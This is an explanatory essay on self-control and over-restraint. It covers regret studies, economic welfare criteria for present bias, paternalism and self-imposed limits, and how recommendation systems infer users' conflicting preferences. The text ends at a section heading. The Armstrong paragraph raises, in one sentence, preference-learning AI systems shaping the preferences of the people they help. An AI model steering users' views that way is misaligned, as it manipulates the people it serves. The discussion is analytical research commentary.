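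How long children wait also depends on what they are used to waiting for. Neuroscience News' *A New Take on the 'Marshmallow Test'* describes research led by the University of Colorado in which children in Kyoto waited three times longer for food than for gifts, while children in Boulder, Colorado, waited nearly four times longer for gifts than for food. If the researchers had tested only food, they might have concluded that the children in Kyoto had more self-control, and if they had tested only gifts, they might have concluded the opposite.

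### Whether favouring long-term goals causes better outcomes

Broader measures of childhood self-control predict adult life much better than the marshmallow test does. In the Dunedin study, which has followed about 1,000 people in New Zealand since birth, researchers combined reports of children's behaviour up to age 11 into a measure of self-control. Children who scored higher had better health, more money and fewer criminal convictions as adults, even after allowing for intelligence and family background.

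Researchers have since found similar links in Britain and among the American children who took the seven-minute marshmallow test. In the American group, ratings of the children's behaviour predicted adult outcomes, but how long they waited for a treat mostly did not. One explanation is that ratings draw on years of behaviour, while the test measures a few minutes on one day. But the ratings also cover attention, hyperactivity, aggression and getting on with others, so a child who does well on them may benefit from being calm and sociable as much as from favouring long-term goals.

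These correlations are useful for prediction, so a school could reasonably offer extra help to children with poor self-control ratings without knowing exactly why they tend to do worse. The correlations are weaker evidence about what would happen if a person favoured her long-term goals more often. Even after researchers adjust for income and intelligence, factors they haven't measured, such as a stable home, good health or a sense that the future is secure, could lead to both patience and success.

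*No evidence for a reciprocal relationship between daily self-control failures and addictive behavior* recorded how often people acted on desires that conflicted with their goals during one week, and again three and six years later. It found no evidence that these lapses and addictive behaviour reinforced each other. Only 170 of the original 331 diary participants completed the final diary, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect, especially if people with serious problems were more likely to drop out.

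Randomised trials deal with confounding better, but their results are mixed. In one trial, boys with serious behavioural problems received training in self-control and social skills, and as adults they earned more and relied less on welfare. Another early programme to improve self-regulation had no detectable long-term effect, and gains from programmes of this kind often fade within a few years. Even the successful trial can't isolate the benefit of self-control, because the boys also learned to get on better with other people.

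None of these studies measured whether people were glad they had given up particular pleasures. A refused dessert counts as a success in the diary studies even if the person later regrets refusing it, and researchers chose education, income and body mass index as long-term goals. Perfectionists in Würzburg reported more conflict and resisted more of their desires than other people. Some of that conflict may have come from standards set too high, and in those cases giving in might have been better.

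## Studies of regret over too much restraint

Consumer researchers look for over-restraint by asking people what they regret and testing whether they will give up money to make themselves have more fun. The diary studies couldn't detect over-restraint.

### Regrets about work and pleasure

The marketing researchers Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan argue in *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006) that guilt about an indulgence fades over time, while the feeling of having missed out grows. On their account, someone who skips work for a party will regret it most soon afterwards, and someone who skips the party for work will regret it most years later.

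In a working-paper version of the article, Keinan and Kivetz describe asking 63 people at an airport or in a city park to recall a choice between work and pleasure. They randomly assigned whether the choice was from the previous week or at least five years earlier, and whether the person had chosen work or pleasure. People then rated their present regret from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot). *Remedying Hyperopia* (Keinan and Kivetz, 2008) reports a repeat of the procedure with 80 students.

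| Average regret | Chose work last week | Chose work 5+ years ago | Chose pleasure last week | Chose pleasure 5+ years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers and park visitors | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Students | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

In both studies, people who had chosen work regretted old choices more than recent ones. The evidence that regret about choosing pleasure fades is weaker. Among the travellers and park visitors, the drop in regret from 2.2 to 1.4 is significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. The drop among the students isn't significant even on that test.

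The studies also differ on which regret is greater in the long run. Travellers and park visitors regretted having chosen work over pleasure long ago far more than having chosen pleasure over work, but the students regretted both about equally. Every average regret rating is below the midpoint of the scale, so these choices didn't trouble people very much.

Keinan and Kivetz also asked 69 students about their winter break, a week after it ended. Half thought about that break, and mostly felt that they should have studied, worked or saved more. The others thought about the previous year's break, and mostly felt that they should have enjoyed themselves, travelled or spent more. But when asked directly whether they regretted too little self-control (1) or too much (7), the second group averaged 4.2, barely above the midpoint, and the first group averaged 3.6. At a reunion, 24 alumni who had graduated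 40 years earlier leaned further towards "too much" than either group of students.

A rival explanation is that regret about a missed party may grow simply because missing it is a failure to act. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found that people regret their actions more in the short run and their failures to act more in the long run. But all the statements about the winter break described things the students hadn't done. If failing to act were the whole explanation, the students' regret about not studying should also have grown over time, but it shrank.

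### How anticipated regret changes purchases

If people can foresee these regrets, thinking about them might change what they choose. Keinan and Kivetz let 122 students choose between two prizes in a real lottery, a $30 voucher for a drugstore chain and a year's subscription to a nightlife magazine. Of the students who first considered which choice they would regret more in ten years, 68% chose the magazine, compared with 34% of those who considered which they would regret more the next day and 40% of those who weren't asked about regret. This suggests that people don't normally consider the distant future when they make such choices, and that doing so makes them more indulgent.

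In a field experiment, 57 people on a bus to a shopping mall considered whether they would regret buying an expensive item of clothing they loved or a cheaper, equally useful one. Later, those who had imagined looking back in ten years reported that 43% of their purchases were things they wanted but didn't need, compared with 26% for those who had imagined looking back the next day. Two judges who didn't know the hypothesis also rated the first group's purchases as more pleasurable. These percentages count purchases instead of shoppers, and one shopper's purchases tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than the number of purchases suggests.

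Before Thanksgiving, 74 students predicted how they would look back on the holiday. Those who imagined looking back after 40 years later spent an average of $134 on shopping, compared with $93 for those who imagined looking back the following week and $63 for those given no particular time. Only the difference between $134 and $63 was statistically significant. Neither shopping experiment checked whether people were later glad they had bought what they did, so the results show that imagined regret can change spending, but not whether the change is for the better.

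Keinan and Kivetz may also be wrong to call this change a relaxation of self-control. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020), in *Exerting self-control ≠ sacrificing pleasure*, object to treating self-control as abstinence from pleasure. In their view, self-control fails when someone violates an important long-term goal and expects to regret it. A student who chooses the magazine because she wants to remember her twenties fondly is acting on a long-term preference. A student who takes the drug store voucher because she has run out of toothpaste isn't restraining herself.

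### Giving up money to make sure of a pleasure

Some people who think they are too strict with themselves will turn down cash to make sure they indulge. In *Self-Control for the Righteous*, Kivetz and Simonson (2002) asked travellers at an American airport whether, if they won a lottery, they would want a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, or cash worth at least as much. Across 15 versions of the question, the median share choosing the luxury was 24%, even though winners could have bought the luxury with the cash.

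Other travellers, all women, chose either an $80 spa treatment or $85 in cash as their prize in a real lottery. When the draw was a week away, 18% chose the spa, compared with 36% when it was 14 weeks away. In a hypothetical version, women also explained their choice. Of the 40 who chose the spa, 83% said that it would make sure they enjoyed the prize, often adding that they would have spent the cash on necessities such as rent.

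A locked savings account stops a person from spending her savings on impulse. Choosing the spa prize is a commitment in the opposite direction, because it stops her from using her winnings for groceries. In both cases she gives something up, $5 in the case of the prize, to remove an option that she expects to take but would rather not.

The effect of the delay is also a preference reversal in the opposite direction from the usual one, since people favour the pleasure from a distance and the prudent option when it is near. Present bias can produce this pattern too, if indulgence brings immediate guilt. Suppose a woman's β is again 0.5. Booking a holiday makes her feel 4 units of guilt at once, and the holiday brings 6 units of enjoyment some months later. On the day of booking, she compares 4 with 0.5 × 6 = 3 and keeps her money. A month earlier, the guilt was in the future as well, so the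 plan was worth

0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1,

and she meant to book. In her case, over-restraint doesn't come from giving the future too much weight. Her short-term preference is to avoid feeling guilty, and it defeats a long-term preference for more enjoyment.

Kivetz and Simonson argue instead that an indulgence is easier to accept when it seems abstract. They found that 36% of people chose a European holiday over slightly more cash when the odds of winning were one in a million, but only 13% did when the odds were one in 50. Present bias alone can't explain this, because longer odds reduce the expected guilt and the expected enjoyment by the same proportion.

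Some people may choose the luxury carelessly, and Kivetz and Simonson checked for this. In one experiment, 25% of people chose a $70 massage or facial over $80 in cash, while 9% of another group chose $70 of grocery credit over the same cash. Few people need to force themselves to buy groceries, so most of the 9% probably had some other reason or weren't paying much attention. The 16-percentage-point difference is therefore a better estimate than 25% of how many people wanted to commit themselves to a pleasure.

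Even some of the people who account for this difference may have other motives. A massage may feel less extravagant when a woman wins it than when she pays for it, so she might enjoy it more without having committed herself to anything. She may also end up spending cash on the rest of her household, which she can't do with a massage. And a woman who would put the $85 towards overdue rent because she needs to isn't over-restrained.

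### Pleasures that people postpone or can't enjoy

People also miss pleasures that they intend to have. Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy studied this in five experiments, published in *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences* (2010). According to CUBIC's blog post *#80 Someday Never Comes*, people visiting a city for two weeks saw more of its sights than people who had lived there for a year. People were also less likely to redeem café vouchers valid for two months than those valid for three weeks, and less likely to use free film tickets with later expiry dates. The trade magazine Gift Shop (2009) quotes a draft of the research, which found that people with longer deadlines thought they were more likely to go.

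The comparison between visitors and residents is weak evidence of a mistake, because residents have jobs to do and may have years left to see the sights. The vouchers are better evidence, because someone with two months to visit a café can do everything that someone with three weeks can. If people plan well, a longer deadline should never make a visit less likely.

This can happen without guilt. Going to the café takes a little trouble today, and next week seems just as convenient, so people put it off, much as O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive worker puts off writing her report. A short deadline gives them fewer chances to delay or forget. Such evidence shows that people miss out on enjoyment, but not that their long-term goals are the cause.

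Others wait because they want the occasion to be special. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Shu and Marissa Sharif on people who save a treat for a perfect moment that doesn't come. Their chocolates go stale, or they end up using a free concert pass on a band they don't much like. Hagen and O'Brien's *Lost time undermines return behavior* found in five experiments that the longer people had gone without something they enjoyed, the more they postponed returning to it, partly because they wanted their return to make up for the wait.

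Even people who make time for a pleasure may not enjoy it. In *Beyond Self-Control* (2021), the psychologists Katharina Bernecker and Daniela Becker developed a questionnaire about how well people enjoy themselves and how often thoughts of conflicting goals intrude, such as unfinished work when they are lying on the sofa. People who enjoyed themselves more easily also reported greater well-being. Intrusive thoughts seemed to be a major obstacle to enjoyment.

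The link with well-being is a correlation, so causation could also run the other way. Someone who is anxious or depressed will probably worry more and enjoy less, whatever her attitude to pleasure. But if intrusive thoughts do cause the problem, committing to an indulgence will help only so much, because a woman who wins a spa visit may still spend it thinking about her email.

This doesn't mean that people with good self-control are likely to be over-restrained. In *Seize the Day! Encouraging Indulgence for the Hyperopic Consumer*, Haws and Poynor (2008) developed a measure of aversion to indulgence and found that this aversion differs from high self-control. Their result fits the finding from Würzburg that people with high trait self-control tried to resist fewer of their desires than others did.

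### Whether later regret is a fair judge

Regret is the most direct evidence of over-restraint, but it is an unreliable guide to whether a choice was right, partly because the studies don't follow the same decision over time. Someone asked to recall a time she chose work at least five years ago may think of a friend's wedding she missed, because she has forgotten the ordinary evenings at the office. Someone asked about last week can only choose from that week's events. Old choices of work might therefore seem more regrettable simply because people remember the worst ones.

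The winter-break study reduces this problem, since every student had a break to think about. But students who had just returned were facing a new term, which may have made them wish they had studied, while those thinking about the previous year's break already knew how that year had turned out.

Knowing the outcome can make sensible restraint look excessive. Suppose a student has a 30% chance of failing an exam if she goes to a party the night before, and a 10% chance if she stays in to revise. Of 100 students who stay in, about 90 pass, and about 70 of those would have passed even if they had gone to the party. Years later, many of the 70 might feel that they missed the party for nothing. But none of them could have known beforehand that they would pass either way, and staying in may have been a good decision for all of them.

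Memory may also favour pleasures. People can picture a holiday decades later, while the benefits of an evening's work are hard to pick out from a degree or a salary. When train travellers explained how two people would feel about having chosen work or a holiday, 53% mentioned things like fun, memories or special experiences if the choice was made 20 years ago, compared with 10% if it was made the day before. People asked about the distant past seem to consider which option was more memorable. This is partly reasonable, since people can enjoy a good memory for years. But a pension or a healthy heart also provides benefits for years, and few people will trace those benefits to what they did on a particular evening.

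Asking about single choices is another problem. In one study, 124 students judged the feelings of someone who had chosen chocolate cake and someone who had chosen fruit salad. They expected the cake eater to feel much less guilty five years after the choice than one day after it, but they didn't expect the salad eater's sense of missing out to grow. Unlike a daily slice, one slice of cake has no noticeable effect on anyone's health after five years, so there is little left to feel guilty about. Keinan and Kivetz argue that missed pleasures add up over a lifetime, but so do calories and debts. They accept that smokers and compulsive buyers have good reason to regret indulging. In Columbia Business School's *Let Them Eat Cake*, Kivetz says the finding is about everyday dilemmas in which the right answer isn't always clear.

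The samples make it hard to say how common over-restraint is. Most participants were American students, travellers or shoppers, many of whom could probably afford an occasional luxury. Students who are still enrolled, and alumni who attend a reunion, are also more likely than average to have done enough work. People who dropped out or fell into debt might wish they had been stricter. Many of the groups were small, and the same two researchers ran both the original work-and-pleasure study and its repeat. Asking a large, varied group about the same decisions after a week, a year and ten years would be a more convincing test.

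Regret felt the next day isn't neutral either, because guilt may be strongest then. Regret is better evidence when people report it both soon afterward and much later. A woman who regrets missing her sister's birthday for a routine shift, both the next morning and ten years later, was probably too strict with herself. If she regrets a dessert on Tuesday but has forgotten it by Friday, her regret is weak evidence of whether she should have eaten it.

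## Arguments over whether the long-term preference should count for more

Regret comes after a choice and changes with time, so a person can't rely on it alone to decide which of two conflicting preferences to act on. Anyone who gives priority to the long-term preference needs other reasons. Four common ones are that people hold this preference for longer, form it in a calmer state, and endorse it on reflection, and that it gives equal weight to every part of their lives. The woman on the sofa could cite all four as reasons for not watching the next video, but each fails in some cases.

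### Four reasons for giving it priority

The woman has wanted more sleep for months, much longer than the minute she has wanted this video. Duration is useful evidence, because a wish that lasts for months has survived many moods and much new information. But the comparison depends on how we describe the short-term preference. She has wanted "one more video" on most nights of those months, so this recurring wish may be as old as her resolution.

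An old preference can also be a bad one. A man might decide at 20 that pleasure is worthless and from then on refuse good food, music and most company. When he is 60, a neighbour invites him to dinner and he badly wants to go. His rule is 40 years older than his wish, but that seems a poor reason for him to stay at home, since he has kept the rule so strictly that he has never found out what he was giving up.

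Calm seems a better test than age, since hunger and craving narrow a person's attention. But people are also in some state when they make plans, and hunger can affect even a choice made a week ahead. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same.

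A calm preference can also be part of an illness. A person with anorexia may consistently refuse food, explain the refusal calmly between meals, and see her wish to eat as a passing weakness. Judged by duration and calm, the refusal is her long-term preference and the wish to eat is the temptation, but her doctors and family have good reason to side with the wish to eat. Someone who trusts calm preferences could reply that the illness distorts her thinking even when she seems calm. That is plausible, but it replaces the test of calm with a test of whether her judgement was impaired when she formed the preference.

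The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of endorsement in a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. People have first-order desires, such as a desire for a drug, and second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to govern what he does. When he takes the drug, he acts against the desire he identifies with. The woman on the sofa is in a similar position if she wishes videos tempted her less.

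Another philosopher, Gary Watson, objected that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If a first-order desire has no special authority, it isn't clear why a desire about it should have any, and appealing to a third-order desire moves the problem up a level. People can also absorb second-order desires from others. A gay man whose family taught him that his attraction to men is shameful may sincerely wish he didn't feel it. If he turns down a date he would have enjoyed, he acts on the desire he endorses. He may have thought about it for years, but reflection helped him very little because he started from a belief he had no good reason to hold.

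The argument from equal weight goes back to Henry Sidgwick, who held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the date of an experience is not in itself a reason to care about it more or less. A person may discount next year's pleasure because she might not live to enjoy it, but not simply because it is next year's. This principle, called temporal neutrality, rules out present bias, but it doesn't always support the long-term preference. A man who plans for decades to live as cheaply as possible so that he can retire rich may be giving his old age too much weight. By Sidgwick's standard, he might do better to give in and take a holiday.

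Derek Parfit questioned temporal neutrality in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, and that these connections weaken over time. If so, a woman might reasonably care less about herself at 80 than about herself next year. Parfit still objected to neglecting one's future. He thought a boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that it may make him suffer in 50 years, does something like a moral wrong, because his older self is in some ways like another person.

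Weakening psychological connections might justify some discounting over decades, but they can't justify much overnight. A woman who stays up watching videos is almost exactly the same person when her alarm goes off at half past six. So if Parfit is right, temporal neutrality is a stronger argument for going to bed than for paying into a pension.

In ordinary cases of temptation, the four reasons usually agree, and following the long-term preference is then a sensible default. The philosopher J. D. Trout reaches a similar position in *A Restriction Maybe, but Is It Paternalism?* (2007). He thinks that more important values should take priority over less important ones, and that the more important values are sometimes short-term. He would still mostly correct people's short-term biases, because few people save too much. He also trusts general long-term goals, such as living longer or retiring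 with more money, more than specific ones, because people are often wrong about whether a particular thing, such as a sports car or a holiday home, will make them happy for years.

### Three verdicts on 6 now or 10 later

Economists who evaluate policies need a rule that they can apply to many people without examining each person's reasons. Three approaches give different answers even for the simple choice used earlier, between 6 units of enjoyment on Friday and 10 on Saturday. The person halves the value of anything that isn't immediate, so on Monday she prefers the 10, but on Friday she takes the 6.

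The long-run criterion measures her welfare as if she had no present bias, which means setting β to 1. The comparison is then between 6 and 10, so she should wait, and giving in leaves her 4 units worse off. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, favour this criterion because it matches how she would judge the choice in advance. They acknowledge that economists haven't agreed on any criterion, and advise checking whether a conclusion also holds under others. One older alternative ranks an outcome higher only if the person finds it better at every point in time. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that this often gives the same answers as the long-run criterion, but here it ranks neither option higher, because she prefers different options on Monday and Friday.

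Under the long-run criterion, indulgence is sometimes the better choice. The woman in the earlier example who felt too guilty to book a holiday would do better to book it, since 6 units of enjoyment outweigh 4 of guilt. However, an economist who applies the criterion within the basic discounting model leaves out the effort of self-control. If holding out until Saturday would take more than 4 units of effort, the person is better off taking the 6 units than waiting.

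Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid taking sides, but their result depends on which of a person's choices the economist counts. Under their rule, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If she chooses the 10 on Monday and the 6 on Friday, the rule doesn't rank them. If the analysis starts on Friday, her Monday choice isn't counted, and the rule ranks the 6 higher.

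According to Bernheim and Rangel, someone who trusts Monday's choice can argue that distance from the reward protects the chooser from whatever causes lapses of self-control. Someone who trusts Friday's can argue that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them, and think about it too abstractly beforehand. They conclude that the choices themselves can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which choice to trust.

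This caution makes the rule nearly useless for some decisions. Suppose each period is a day and a person has a mild present bias, with β at 0.95 and δ at 1. In a long series of daily decisions, present bias can affect every step, so Bernheim and Rangel's formula multiplies by β again for each day of delay. A reward 30 days away must then be about 4.7 times (1 / 0.95^30) as large as one today to count as better. A reward a year away must be more than 100 million times as large. The rule can help evaluate putting off a chore until tomorrow, but, as Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge, it helps very little with saving for retirement.

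Bernheim and Rangel suggest making the rule more decisive by discarding choices in which a person misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, but this isn't evidence that they want to be hit by a car. They argue that some drug use is similar, citing evidence that repeated use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user encounters familiar cues. Under this approach, if the woman on the sofa at midnight thinks she will stop after one video but will actually watch ten, there is a case for disregarding her choice. If she knows exactly how tired she will be and keeps watching anyway, her choice counts as much as the one she made at breakfast.

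They also consider counting only plans that a person settles all at once, and ignoring those she makes step by step. For someone dividing her spending across many periods, this favours the plan that looks best to her at the start. If the first period is short, that plan is close to the best one by the long-run criterion. This approach doesn't resolve the choice between the 6 and the 10, because she could settle that choice all at once on either Monday or Friday.

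### Whether one of the preferences is the true one

Many behavioural economists hope to resolve such conflicts by working out what a person would choose if she reasoned perfectly. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. In Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's version, it means asking what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. They know of no psychological theory that explains how such an agent would form its preferences.

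They illustrate the problem with a man called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but perfect knowledge, memory, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not determine how much enjoyment a given improvement in health is worth to him. If they don't, he could choose whichever dessert is more prominent without making any error, and Joe has no hidden preference for an economist to discover.

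If that is right, there may be no fact about whether the person choosing between 6 and 10 "really" wants the 10. She wants it on Monday but not on Friday, and neither preference has to be a mistake. Infante and colleagues suggest looking for a standard that respects people's choices without having to identify the preferences behind them, such as Sugden's opportunity criterion. Under that criterion, both rewards would presumably stay available on Friday, and there would be nothing wrong with her taking the 6.

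Their objection is weaker against the example of the 6 and the 10 than against that of the cake and the fruit, because the numbers already put both rewards on a single scale of enjoyment, and it is hard to see what could make 6 as good as 10. Real temptations are seldom measured this way. The woman on the sofa has to compare an amusing hour with a less tiring day, and somebody has to decide how much each is worth before anyone can apply the long-run criterion.

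Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes, such as a household paying more than it needs to for identical electricity. They also allow that it may be reasonable to describe a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit as having a far-sighted system and a short-sighted one, but they doubt that this description fits everyday inconsistencies.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural view, an economist can ask what coherent preferences would look like without supposing that an inner agent already has them. This answers the complaint about the inner agent, but coherence alone doesn't favour the long-term preference, because the person choosing between 6 and 10 could become coherent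 by deciding on Monday that she wants the 6. According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, the wider disagreement arises because some economists assume that the preferences that count don't vary with context, while others treat the consumer as sovereign.

### Asking the person which preference should win

A simpler approach might be to ask the person herself which of her preferences should prevail. Her answer would be a meta-preference, and many people would say that their long-term goals should come first. Bernheim and Rangel point out a difficulty with relying on this. She would have to decide between Monday's choice and Friday's before Friday, while the reward is still some way off. A judgement made from a distance can't be an impartial guide to whether such judgements deserve priority. Asking her on Sunday instead would bring back the problems with regret.

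Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, gives an example in *Humans are not agents* that doesn't involve craving or weak will. A man wants not to live beyond 100. But every year he also wants to be alive the following year, and that will never change. Together, his yearly wishes amount to a wish to live forever, which contradicts his wish not to live beyond 100.

Armstrong then supposes that the man has no settled view about which wish matters more, and that someone else schedules his appointments. The scheduler must send him to one of two philosophers. One will persuade him to follow his long-term preferences and the other his short-term ones, and whichever he meets first will convince him permanently. The scheduler can't defer to the man's own view about which wish matters more, because the choice of philosopher determines what that view will be.

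The four reasons for priority don't give a clear answer here either. He has felt the yearly wish for as long as the other, and he can be calm when he feels it. Temporal neutrality gives him no reason to stop at 100 if the years after that would be good ones. What he would endorse on reflection depends on the appointment.

The problem in the story is more extreme than it usually is. A real adviser could arrange for the man to hear both philosophers, or tell him how much the order of the meetings matters. There is also no hurry, because his two wishes don't conflict until he turns 100. But milder versions are common, because the way a question is framed can influence an answer that a person hasn't yet worked out. Armstrong applies this to AI systems that learn people's preferences while helping them, since they would have many opportunities to shape those preferences.

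### Paternalism and limits that people choose

The arguments leave so much room for disagreement that it matters who decides. The usual objection to favouring people's long-term preferences is that it is paternalistic. Trout uses a standard definition of paternalism as interfering with someone against their will on the grounds that they will be better off.

Trout replies that such interference often does not go against the person's will. His example is someone who wants a pastry every morning and also wants to retire with more money. A measure that helps this person save would conflict with the first desire but serve the second. The person probably also has a second-order desire for the judgement and willpower to save. Trout therefore does not consider a regulation paternalistic if it helps people carry out their long-term goals. He would allow intervention when a fully informed person, judging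 by an unbiased standard, would have decided differently.

This makes the charge of paternalism too easy to dismiss. Suppose an official took the man's pastry money every morning and paid it into his pension. The official would be serving a goal the man has, but the man could fairly complain that nobody had asked him. Almost everyone would like more money in retirement, but that doesn't show how many pastries any particular person would give up for it.

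A woman who sets her own eleven o'clock limit has decided how much scrolling to give up for sleep. At midnight the limit frustrates her current desire, but so does any plan that later becomes inconvenient. Trout distinguishes this narrow sense of "against her will" from a broader one, in which a measure must go against all the desires she would admit to if asked. A limit she chose will rarely do that, because even at midnight she may say she wants to be rested tomorrow. A self-imposed limit can still turn out badly, as it did for the Philippine savers who defaulted on their contracts, but choosing a bad limit for oneself is different from having someone else impose it.

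Soft paternalism is a middle course. In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, which Trout quotes, the state may stop people from harming themselves only if their conduct is substantially involuntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is voluntary. The two-minute delay in the phone experiment is similar because it gives someone who was scrolling without thinking a chance to notice.

### Whether an earlier self may bind a later one

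A limit that stays locked is harder to justify, because the person who set it may no longer agree with it. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its title from the classic case. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. The crew seem right to obey, because Ulysses knew beforehand that he would beg to be untied, he is glad afterwards that they didn't listen, and untying him would probably have killed him.

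In the 1980s, the economist Thomas Schelling discussed the example of a woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during labour even if she begs for it. When she does beg, she may be in the same position as Ulysses. But she may also have discovered that the pain is far worse than she had imagined, which would make her later preference the better informed one. Schelling didn't assume that the earlier self was the authentic one. He also pointed out that the law doesn't generally enforce promises people make to themselves, because the recipient of a promise can release the person who made it.

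Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He is afraid of losing his ideals, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. By middle age his values have changed, and he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought she might still feel bound to the young man, who is no longer there to release her. But the older man is thinking clearly and may hold his new views for the rest of his life. Holding him to the document is close to letting one person give away another's property.

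The signs that separate a reversal from a change of mind also apply here. The woman on the sofa usually learns nothing important before midnight and is sorry by breakfast, so locking the app until morning is easy to defend. A lock she set at 25 and couldn't remove at 40 would need a much better justification.

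## How recommendation systems infer and serve conflicting preferences

A recommendation system chooses which video, post or article to show someone next, usually by predicting what they will click on, watch or share. A woman who has resolved to be asleep by eleven may still be watching videos at midnight. The system has a long record of what she has watched but no record of her resolution. If she watches ten more videos, the viewing record will look the same whether she is enjoying them a great deal or failing to stop.

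A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person does rather than what they say. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, argue that algorithms fail users largely because designers treat revealed preferences as what people want on reflection. They don't think profit is the whole explanation, since non-profit organisations and governments have the same problem. In one of their examples, Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films but stream the lowbrow shows it recommends. In another, people save more for retirement when the money comes out of future pay rises than when it comes out of present income, so an algorithm would infer that they like saving if it had data only on the first arrangement, and that they don't if it had data only on the second.

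### Longer use can mean more value or less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the crisps, and the host wonders whether to refill the bowl. The guest may want more, or may hope that someone will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

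In one model, a user has an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". If a video appeals to system 1, she goes straight to the next one. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether she opens the app, and it correctly predicts what system 1 will do.

The average value of a video to system 2, while it is still interested, is v. The chance that system 2 wants another video after each one is q, and the chance that a video appeals to system 1 is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. W is what she could have gained by doing something else for the length of a video. On average,

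videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos she watches until system 2 is satisfied. The second covers those she watches afterwards because system 1 keeps her watching. She loses W on each of these later videos and gains nothing from them.

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1. The platform then changes its content in one of two ways.

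| Content | q | p | Videos watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from five videos to nine, but one nearly doubles the value she gets from it and the other removes most of that value. A platform that measured only session length couldn't tell the two changes apart. If it made the content even more moreish, sessions would keep getting longer until p reached 5/6. Beyond that point the net value is negative, so she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

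Moreish content isn't always bad for the viewer, because the videos that are hardest to stop watching may also be better. If a video's value v rises with its moreishness p, so that v = 2 + p, she does best when p is about 0.55 and she watches about six videos. Her sessions are longest when p is about 0.9, but she then watches more than 14 videos and gains nothing overall. Sessions can also grow without any temptation, for instance if a platform offers a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

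Under the model, a platform could try to find out which kind of content it has by surveying people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. But it shouldn't simply minimise unwanted time, because people who never open the app also spend no unwanted time on it.

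Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform cares only about its users' welfare, so the harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour, not from greed. They also assume that a user's system 2 is right about what is good for her. If she is too strict with herself, some of the videos that the model counts as a loss might benefit her.

### Working backwards from a lapse

Another approach allows for lapses when interpreting a person's choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that simulates people who discount the future hyperbolically, then infers which preferences best explain the observed choices.

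In one test, a program infers the preferences of imaginary people from the routes they take through a small town to find something to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in. If she had just wanted doughnuts, she would have gone to another branch of the shop closer to where she started. The program infers that she is probably naive about temptation, and that she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to walk past the shop. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the problem, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

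In another test, a person eats doughnuts on two trips and takes the long route to the café on a third. The program gives a 59% probability that this person prefers the café. A version that doesn't allow for temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as a random error. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

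These figures are close to even odds, and the 54% has a margin of error of seven percentage points. Evans and colleagues also used human judgement as their standard, so the agreement shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either are correct. Much of the evidence comes from the detour, which makes little sense unless the person is avoiding something. A user who sets a limit on her phone provides similar evidence, but most people who scroll late at night do not.

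A mistaken belief could also explain Beth's choice. She may have set out for a noodle shop she thought was open, found it closed and settled for the café. When the test left open whether Beth had accurate information, both the program and the human judges rated explanations based on mistaken beliefs above those based on temptation.

### Why more data can't settle the question

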